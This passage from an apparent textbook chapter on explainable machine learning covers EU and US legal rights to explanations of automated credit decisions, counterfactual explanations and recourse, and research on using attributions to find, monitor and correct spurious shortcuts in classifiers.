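The EU's highest court, the CJEU, settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK, relying on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the assessment, but the company went to court instead, claiming a trade secret.

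Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford the contract. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained itself adequately, and the ruling became final. But the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, even though the company had added nothing to its explanation since then.

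CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the CJEU how much of this information EU law required the company to disclose.

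The CJEU held that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, not as a separate source of rights, and reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The ruling is close to Selbst and Powles's argument and rejects the central claim of Wachter and colleagues.

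The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a form that is concise and easy to understand. CK must be able to tell which of her data the company used. The company must explain the procedure even if it is complex, and neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough. The CJEU suggested that the Viennese court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

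The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. An explanation based on a surrogate that used different features, as in Rudin's example of race and rearrest, would probably fail this requirement, however often the surrogate agreed with the original model. A statement of how different data would have changed the result can be exactly true but reveals little about the procedure. The CJEU left the national court free to ask for more than such a statement.

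The judgment also limits the use of trade secrets to refuse access. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that consumers still have no right to obtain the protected information directly, but calls the judgment a first step. In Wisconsin, by contrast, neither the judges who ruled on the score nor the defendant had seen its weights.

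An authority with access to the system can also run the model again to check the explanation. This makes enforcement especially important, and in CK's case it was the weakest step. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the national court still had to decide the dispute. By then, more than five years had passed since the final ruling in CK's favour.

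### Decisions that people make with a model's help

The right that the CJEU recognised applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the court had interpreted this condition broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. But a decision by a judge or loan officer who weighs a score against other evidence may fall outside the rule.

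Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers some of these cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can request an explanation if an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain what role the system played and the "main elements of the decision taken".

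Article 86 applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list covers fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. National or EU law can create exceptions. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant refused a loan by a fully automated system would therefore rely on the GDPR.

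A bank could describe the system's role without an explanation method, for example by saying that an officer saw the score and agreed with it. The main elements of the decision are harder to describe if the officer followed a low score without knowing what had lowered it. The bank would then need to find out something about the model, even though Article 86 doesn't mention the model's internal logic.

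It is doubtful that anyone can use this right yet, because in July 2026 the EU published amendments that postponed many of the high-risk rules. The Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026, but the requirements for Annex III systems moved to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not postpone Article 86. It does postpone Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, apart from a paragraph on guidelines.

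Before the amendments passed, the European Commission considered this problem in a presentation included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It argued that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect, because no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which the EU did not postpone. The Commission's reading seems stronger, since a system must be high-risk as well as listed, but it does not bind the courts.

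Some people may have to wait beyond December 2027 for a right to an explanation. The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) adds that suppliers may continue to sell units of an older model if its design stays the same. A private lender could therefore keep using an unchanged scoring system without owing explanations under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated decisions.

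### Changes under discussion

The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, Article 22 would go from prohibiting automated decisions with exceptions to permitting them under conditions. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would allow more automated decisions but would not by itself remove the duty to explain them under Article 15.

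The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems less willing to change Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council draft appeared to drop the proposed changes. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own. The changes were still a proposal in mid-November, so the existing GDPR remained the law.

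Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that, under the Council's position, an organisation could treat a request as excessive if it showed "an abusive intention", for example if someone sent many similar requests solely to cause harm. A rejected applicant's ordinary request for an explanation would not meet that description, but an organisation that wanted to delay could use the rule to dispute her motives.

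### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't reply only that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

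The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, warned lenders in 2022 that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from the duty to give specific reasons. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but the duty comes from the Act.

The commentary also describes two ways to find the reasons for a low score. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. This choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for Shapley values.

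Suppose the lender in the earlier loan model approves scores of 0.50 or more. An applicant with a steady income, missed payments and long residence, written (1,0,1), scores 0.40. Clearing her payment record would raise the score to 0.90. With baseline (0,0,0), the Shapley values are 0.30 for income and zero for the other two features. Her payment record gets zero because the baseline person has also missed payments. From these values she would learn that her income helped her, but not why the lender refused her.

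When she is compared with an approved applicant, (1,1,1), payment history receives −0.50 and the other features receive zero. When she is compared with the average applicant, under the assumptions used earlier, payment history receives about −0.21. The attribution method is the same in every comparison, but only these two identify the reason for the refusal. A lender that uses SHAP for these notices should therefore choose a baseline that fits the question and be able to justify it.

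### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation removes the need to choose a baseline by stating what would have changed the decision. For example, with no missed payments, the applicant would have scored 0.90 and received the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it and learn how to get a different result, without requiring the company to disclose the whole model.

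Their method searches for altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here x is the applicant's data, f is the model and y′ is the desired score. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises changes to the applicant's data. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k usually varies between people. Dividing by MADₖ makes a change of 1,000 count for less in a feature where people differ by tens of thousands. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to y′.

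Take another made-up model, with income and debt in thousands:

score = 0.30 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt

An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 0.40. She could reach 0.50 by earning 10 more or owing 5 less. If the MAD is 8 for income and 2.5 for debt, these changes have distances of 1.25 and 2, so the method selects the higher income. With λ at 625, it stops at an income of 39 and a score of 0.49. Raising λ to 6,250 brings the income to 39.9. Measured in money, the debt reduction would have been the smaller change, so the advice depends on how distance is defined, just as LIME's numbers depend on σ.

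Other combinations would also work, such as earning 4 more and owing 3 less. Each would be an accurate explanation of the model, and a lender can choose which to disclose. It might mention income, which the applicant can do little about, and leave out a debt she could repay next week. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan warned in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that this choice gives companies considerable power over the people they are supposed to inform. Showing several counterfactuals reduces that power, although a long list would be harder to use.

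### When the advice is impossible to follow

A true counterfactual may describe a change that nobody can make. The applicant with missed payments can't go back and pay on time. In the loan model, nobody with missed payments can score more than 0.40, whatever their income or residence, so she can't be approved until the lender stops counting those payments. She can still use the counterfactual to contest the decision. If the missed payments belong to someone with a similar name, it shows her which record to correct.

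Recourse is the ability to obtain a different decision by changing things within one's control. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built it into the search:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) ≥ threshold and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is a set of changes to the applicant's data, and A(x) contains only the changes she could make. For example, A(x) can exclude a lower age or limit how much she could earn. For linear models, their program finds the easiest permitted change or proves that there isn't one. A lender could run it before using a model to count how many rejected applicants would have no recourse. Someone still has to decide what each applicant can reasonably change and how hard each change would be for her.

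Even a permitted change can alter other features. An applicant who takes a better-paid job also resets her time in the current job to zero, which may lower her score. The search by Wachter and colleagues treats each feature as if it could change alone. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argued in *Algorithmic Recourse* that good advice therefore needs a model of how one change in the applicant's circumstances causes others, which lenders seldom have.

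The lender may also replace its model before she applies again. The CJEU's judgment requires an explanation of the decision already made, but does not oblige the lender to approve her if she follows the advice. Counterfactuals are therefore more reliable for contesting a past decision than for preparing a new application, unless the lender promises to honour them for a fixed period.

### Discrimination that no single explanation shows

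Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups and rejects 600 from one and 300 from the other. Every rejected applicant gets a true explanation, such as missed payments or an unsteady income. None of the 900 explanations shows that one group's rejection rate is twice the other's. They also can't show whether the features behind this difference predict repayment equally well for both groups.

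A counterfactual can reveal direct use of a protected characteristic. When Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tested their method on a model that predicted law students' grades, some of the counterfactuals changed a Black student's race to white, so the model must have used race. But a counterfactual that keeps race the same doesn't prove that race had no effect. If the model uses postcodes as a proxy for race, no counterfactual will change race.

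Finding this kind of discrimination requires comparing outcomes across many people, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Auditors need to know which group each person belongs to, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. Cuatrecasas reports that the amended AI Act allows organisations to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards, but that this provision does not require them to look for bias.

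People affected by a system can sometimes gather part of the evidence themselves. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers used GDPR access requests to defend their rights at work. Each driver's data show how the company treated that driver, and a union can combine hundreds of drivers' records to look for patterns. The European Trade Union Institute has warned that the European Commission's proposed changes would weaken workers' data-protection rights. The risk for auditing is that companies could refuse such requests more easily, leaving gaps in the combined records that explanations of individual decisions could not fill.

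## Finding a model's faults with explanations

A model's developers have a better chance of finding its faults than a union or an outside auditor, who may have only the explanations that the company has released. The developers can produce thousands of explanations, and when one looks strange, they can change the input and run the model again. Ideally, they find faults before the model is in use. They mainly look for spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with it.

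### Why a good test score can hide a fault

Developers usually test a model on examples they set aside from the same collection as the training data. A spurious feature that predicts the label in the training examples also predicts it in the test examples, so a model that relies on that feature still gets a good test score. Its accuracy drops only when it is applied to data from elsewhere.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated how explanations can expose a model's faults, using a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts contained headers and author names that revealed the correct label. The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many of these clues by hand, then tested both on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

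| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer relying on the test score would choose the first classifier, which was only slightly better than guessing on the new pages. Crowd workers who were not experts in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier when they saw explanations of both side by side. Their task was easier than a developer's usual one because they could compare a bad model with a less bad one.

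### Wolves, huskies and snow

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the model misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the model in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the image regions that most influenced each prediction, and answered the same questions again.

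| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase from 12 to 25 is large, and three independent evaluators judged the answers. But the experiment had no sound model for comparison, so it can't show whether the explanations would also have made students distrust a good one. Some students may also have looked harder because they were asked the same questions twice. The fault was unusually easy to recognise, since snow is obviously not part of a wolf, and nearly half the students had thought of snow from the two mistakes alone.

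### How clustering found a tag on horse pictures

A real dataset may have thousands of images and no convenient pair of mistakes. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

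An older type of classifier, which summarises small patches of an image statistically, scored 80.5% on the standard accuracy measure for recognising horses. A neural network scored 81.6%, so the test gave little reason to distrust either. Heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the network responded to the horse and rider, while the older classifier often responded to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

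Researchers had first noticed the tag by looking at individual heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues then developed a method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), to find such patterns without somebody having to look at every map. Together with a check on the result, it works as follows:

1. A program computes a heat map for every image of a class.
2. It shrinks the maps and gives them all the same shape, which makes them quicker to compare.
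3. It groups similar maps by spectral clustering. This method links each map to the ones most like it and calculates a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the pattern of links. If the maps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap slightly, so the program looks for a sudden jump from small values to larger ones.
4. A person looks at examples from each group and forms a hypothesis about what the model is using.
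5. The person changes that part of the input and runs the model again.

For horses, the older classifier's maps formed four groups. One focused on the horse and rider, and another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two focused on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. Changing the pictures confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered this classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the neural network's, and adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's classification from "car" to "horse".

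SpRAy also revealed an unsuspected fault, this time in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the developers had filled the empty margins by repeating the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced a band of plain blue, which the network had learned to use as a cue. People had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem. When Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the margins differently, the network's output changed considerably.

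The method compares where the maps are bright, so it is best at finding faults that recur in the same place. That is probably why the tag produced two groups instead of one. A slight colour cast over every picture of a class might not produce a distinct group. The method also can't determine whether a group represents a fault. For example, the older classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, which works for sorting holiday photos but not for finding wrecks on a beach.

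### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar models to find out what they relied on. As in the published studies, the positive and negative images came from different sources. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific papers and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, even the style of lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis.

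The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. The drop showed that the models had a fault but didn't identify it. DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

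To test the letters, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image and measured the change in the model's log-odds of COVID-19. The log-odds rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides them by about 280. For comparison, the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the letters did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. These figures come from one pair of images, so the typical effect may be smaller, but the comparison makes it unlikely that the editing itself caused the changes.

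The maps also highlighted the patients' shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners raised its log-odds by 6.57. The Spanish data had the same difference in posture, so a model could use it and still do well there. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that testing on data from new hospitals may not be enough to expose a shortcut, and that developers should be required to use explanations before a medical model reaches patients.

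Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models. The team had trained these itself, as variations on a representative design, because other researchers had published instructions instead of trained models. The audit is strong evidence against that way of building a model, but it doesn't prove that any particular published model used the letters. However, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names such shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few models fit for clinical use.

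Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers trained classifiers to detect one suspected shortcut each, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative cases, a diagnostic model could use the same shortcut. The researchers found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This approach needs no explanations, but it finds only the shortcuts somebody has thought to test for.

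### Planted faults

DeGrave and colleagues also had some idea of what to look for. An earlier study had found that pneumonia models used text on X-rays, and the team knew from the drop in performance that something was wrong. To test how well explanations work without such hints, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether other people notice it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, the network labelled 97% of them as the animal they had been paired with, so it had learned the backgrounds. All 15 attribution methods they tested gave weight to the background, as a faithful explanation should.

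People used this information less than the researchers had hoped. In a related experiment, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sold models for recognising dog breeds. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on a spurious background, but with Integrated Gradients it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps of the faulty model highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended it. They rejected models more firmly when the predicted breeds were visibly wrong. Relying on wrong predictions is a problem because a model that uses a spurious feature often gives the right answer.

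Attributions also failed to reveal mislabelled training examples. Adebayo and colleagues switched the labels of 10% of the training images and compared the attribution maps for those images with maps from a model trained on the correct labels. The maps were very similar, with scores from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical.

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared faults that users knew about with faults they didn't. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. The data were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. To check that a model had learned the fault, they took images that it placed in other classes, added the planted feature, and calculated

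spurious score = share of these images that switch to the planted class

They called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and every planted feature.

When the researchers gave the faulty models images with the tag or the stripes, attribution maps highlighted the planted feature. The blurred background was much harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. TCAV, which tests whether a named concept affects a model's prediction of a class, also detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur.

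The maps also raised false alarms by highlighting tags that the model ignored. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Across the four attribution methods and three datasets, the similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for faulty models and from 0.41 to 0.81 for sound models that ignored the tag. For gradients on the dog photographs, the sound model scored higher than the faulty one, at 0.76 against 0.71. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, and the developer has to remove the tag and rerun the model to find out. TCAV was less prone to false alarms.

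In the final experiment, 200 people rated sound and faulty dog-breed models on the same scale from 1 to 5. Half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received an explicit warning about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
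| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants clearly turned against the faulty model only when they had both TCAV scores and a warning. Without a warning, no explanation led them to reject it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these methods are ineffective against unknown faults. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to stop a faulty model from being released. But SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the unwarned participants' median rating of the faulty model by one point while leaving the sound model's at 4. One-point differences between medians are uncertain evidence, though. The warned participants who saw only predictions preferred the faulty model to the sound one, probably by chance.

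*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' own figures are compatible with this. On hand X-rays without a tag, gradient maps of the faulty and sound models had a similarity of only 0.37, which counts as weak on their scale. But a developer usually has no sound version of the model for comparison, and a difference between maps of untagged images wouldn't show that the faulty model relies on the tag.

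### Why unknown faults are harder to find

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a tag can choose an image that contains one, explain the score for the class the tag might favour, and check whether the explanation highlights the tag. Without that suspicion, the developer has to come across a tagged image by chance. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so ten randomly chosen pictures would include at least one tagged picture nearly 90% of the time. If only one picture in 100 had it, ten pictures would include none about 90% of the time, and the developer would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing the tag at least once.

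The developer then has to recognise what the map means. A bright patch over a printed tag is easy to interpret. But if the model relies on blur, the map may show a bright background, which could also mean that the model uses the scenery or the animal's outline. TCAV doesn't help, because the user has to choose which concept to test first. Because models without faults also produce odd maps, a developer without a hypothesis has many suspicious details to check and no obvious place to start.

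Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this difficulty by simulating users. They added ten artificial features that predicted the label only in the training and validation data, and programmed the simulated users to distrust any artificial feature that appeared in an explanation. LIME helped these users choose the better of two models, but they recognised every fault they were shown, which real users often can't do.

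The aeroplane margins are the best counterexample, since nobody had suspected them. Yet they also fit the pattern, because people who looked at heat maps one at a time had missed them and found them only by comparing the whole class. Explaining many outputs and grouping the results deals with the problem of finding the right image, but someone who knows the subject well still has to see that a group is wrong.

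### Monitoring a model in use

A model that was reliable at release can become unreliable later, for instance when a supplier changes a data format or a new group of customers arrives. Operators usually watch for changes in the inputs and, once outcomes are known, in the error rate. A lender may wait years to learn whether borrowers repaid, but it can compute feature attributions on the day of each decision. Each week, it can average the size of each feature's attributions and compare the averages with those from the training data.

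Amazon included a check of this kind in SageMaker Clarify, a commercial monitoring tool. It ranks the features by their attributions in live data and calculates

score = DCG(live order) / DCG(training order), where DCG = Σ aᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Here aᵢ is the training-data attribution of the feature in position i. The score is 1 if the order hasn't changed, and according to Amazon's documentation, the tool raises an alarm when the score falls below 0.90. Suppose the average attributions in a lender's training data were 0.30 for income, 0.20 for debt and 0.05 for postcode. If debt overtakes income in live data, the score is about 0.92 and the tool raises no alarm. If postcode rises to first place, the score drops to about 0.75 and the tool raises one. But if postcode's attribution rises from 0.05 to 0.19 and the others stay the same, the order is unchanged and the score remains 1, although postcode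 now has almost four times as much influence. An operator should therefore also watch the size of each attribution.

Monitoring attributions shows which input changes matter to the model. In the earlier loan model, a sudden fall in the number of applicants with long residence would trigger an input alarm, but the attribution for length of residence would stay at zero because the model ignores that feature. If the model and the baseline stay the same, attributions can change only when the inputs do, so monitoring them adds no information to a complete record of the inputs.

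For the same reason, attribution monitoring can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Suppose hospitals stopped giving pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressive treatment. More of these patients would die, but a model that rated them as low risk would still receive the same inputs and give the same predictions and attributions, so the problem would show up only in the death records.

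Once outcomes are known, an operator can divide the model's error, rather than its output, among the features. Lundberg and colleagues tested this in 2020 on a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the share of the error attributed to one of the rooms changed clearly when the swap began.

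Looking at the maps is a poor substitute for such calculations. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for pictures of clothing from a network trained on clothing with maps for the same pictures from networks trained on other subjects. When they used Integrated Gradients and a network trained on handwritten digits, the visual similarity was 0.69, but the rank correlation between the pixels' attributions was about zero. A person glancing at the two maps could easily think that both networks were working normally. The experiment changed the network, not the images, so it provides little evidence about how quickly a monitor would detect a gradual change in the inputs.

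### What practitioners use explanations for

Debugging was one of the most common reasons for using explanations among the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed about a recent project. Respondents could choose several goals, and 52.9% chose debugging, while 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data and the same share wanted to increase trust. Only three people (8.8%) mentioned complying with regulations. With so few respondents, the true share for compliance could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 24%, and lawyers or compliance staff might have answered differently.

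The survey recorded what people hoped to achieve and how helpful they found explanations, but not how many faults they discovered. It found that 44.1% had trouble checking the quality of an explanation and 26.5% were unclear on how to set a method's parameters. Being unable to check an explanation is less serious in debugging than in most other uses, because a developer who suspects a tag can cut it out and run the model again. But 38.2% also had difficulty fitting explanations into their workflow, and a developer who never does the second run can't confirm the suspicion.

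## Correcting a model through its explanations

After confirming that an image classifier relies on a printed tag, a developer can use explanations to help repair the classifier. A program shows a person what influenced a prediction, the person marks anything that should not have counted, and the program uses the marks to change the model. The person then checks new explanations and repeats the process if necessary.

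The developer can use a mark to change the model in several ways. She could delete the feature, for example by cropping the tag out of every photograph, or add corrected examples, such as copies of the horse pictures with the tag painted over. She could also retrain the model with a penalty that grows whenever its explanations highlight the tag, or edit the trained network so that it no longer passes on information about the tag. Researchers had already tested correction with people before the teams in DARPA's programme started work.

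### Editing the words a classifier uses

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) described a prototype called EluciDebug. It looked like an email program and sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. Its classifier counted how often each word occurred in each folder and combined the counts into a probability. A chart showed how strongly each word pointed to either folder.

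Users could add words, remove them, or drag a bar to change a word's importance. Raising a bar added imaginary occurrences of the word. If "goalie" had appeared twice in hockey messages, adding eight made the classifier treat it as if it had appeared ten times. Because the chart showed the numbers the classifier used, users were editing the model itself, not an approximation of it.

The experiment had 77 participants with little or no programming experience. They started with ten labelled messages and had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. Forty had the chart, and the other 37 could only label more messages. Kulesza and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of a folder's messages that the classifier finds with the share of messages it puts there that belong there (1 is perfect). The group with the chart averaged 0.85, against 0.77 for the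 group without it.

The ranking reversed when the researchers recalculated both groups' classifiers using every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list. The group that could only label then scored 0.94, and the group with the chart scored 0.87. People with the chart had labelled 47 messages on average, and the others 182. Each action with the chart improved the classifier more, so explanations helped most when people could make only a few corrections. Labelling alone may work better if it is quick and there are plenty of messages.

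Ribeiro and colleagues tried word removal on a model that people could not read, their classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism, which had done little better than guessing on new web pages. Crowd workers saw LIME's ten-word explanations of ten posts and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The program deleted those words and retrained the classifier. Ten workers did the first round. In each of the next two rounds, five new workers continued from each classifier produced in the previous round, so the last round produced 250 classifiers.

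Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. The workers removed about 200 words in three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes. Accuracy rose more when a program chose posts that covered many important words than when it chose posts at random. But no group removed words without seeing explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed to the improvement.

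Deleting a feature is a crude repair because it affects every example. It also doesn't suit photographs, where the same pixel may show a tag in one picture and a horse's leg in another.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty that lets the marks differ from one example to the next. For each example n, a person sets Aₙ_d to 1 if input d should not matter and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

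Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual error on the labels, where yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters θ. The middle term, which is new, adds the squared gradient for every marked input, so the loss is lower when the model is insensitive to those inputs.

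A made-up logistic model with two classes shows the effect. Its first input describes an animal's shape, and its second records a watermark that a person has marked as irrelevant. If p is the probability of one class, the other has probability 1 − p, and the slope of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to the watermark is

w₂(1 − p) − w₂p = w₂(1 − 2p)

With p = 0.9 and a watermark weight of w₂ = 2, the slope is −1.6 and its square is 2.56. Reducing w₂ to 0.5 changes the slope to −0.4 and its square to 0.16. The prediction stays at 0.9 only if the weight on shape grows to compensate. If shape isn't informative enough, the error on the labels rises, and λ₁ determines how much of that error remains after training.

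Developers usually tune such a setting on held-out data, but here the held-out data contain the same watermark. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. When they set it much higher, the model did no better than guessing. This may be because, as in the example, the slope is zero at p = 0.5 whatever the weight, so training can also reduce the penalty by making predictions less certain.

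"Right for the Right Reasons" penalised gradients because LIME would have been too slow. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain one picture of a digit, while computing a gradient took 0.000045 seconds. For 60,000 training pictures, LIME would take more than a day and gradients about three seconds, and the program has to recompute the explanations throughout training.

To test the penalty, they added a small grey square to a corner of each digit picture. Its shade revealed the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. The network's test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. When they marked the squares and applied the penalty, accuracy returned to the ordinary level.

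### Learning from corrected examples

The penalty needs a model with gradients, which rules out random forests. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a method that works with any model. They called it CAIPI, after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because it uses LIME. It repeats five steps:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example that would be informative, often one about which the model is unsure.
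2. It shows a person the model's prediction and LIME's explanation.
3. The person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that part.
4. The program makes copies of the example with the same label, but replaces the marked part with random or alternative values.
5. It adds the copies to the training data and retrains the model.

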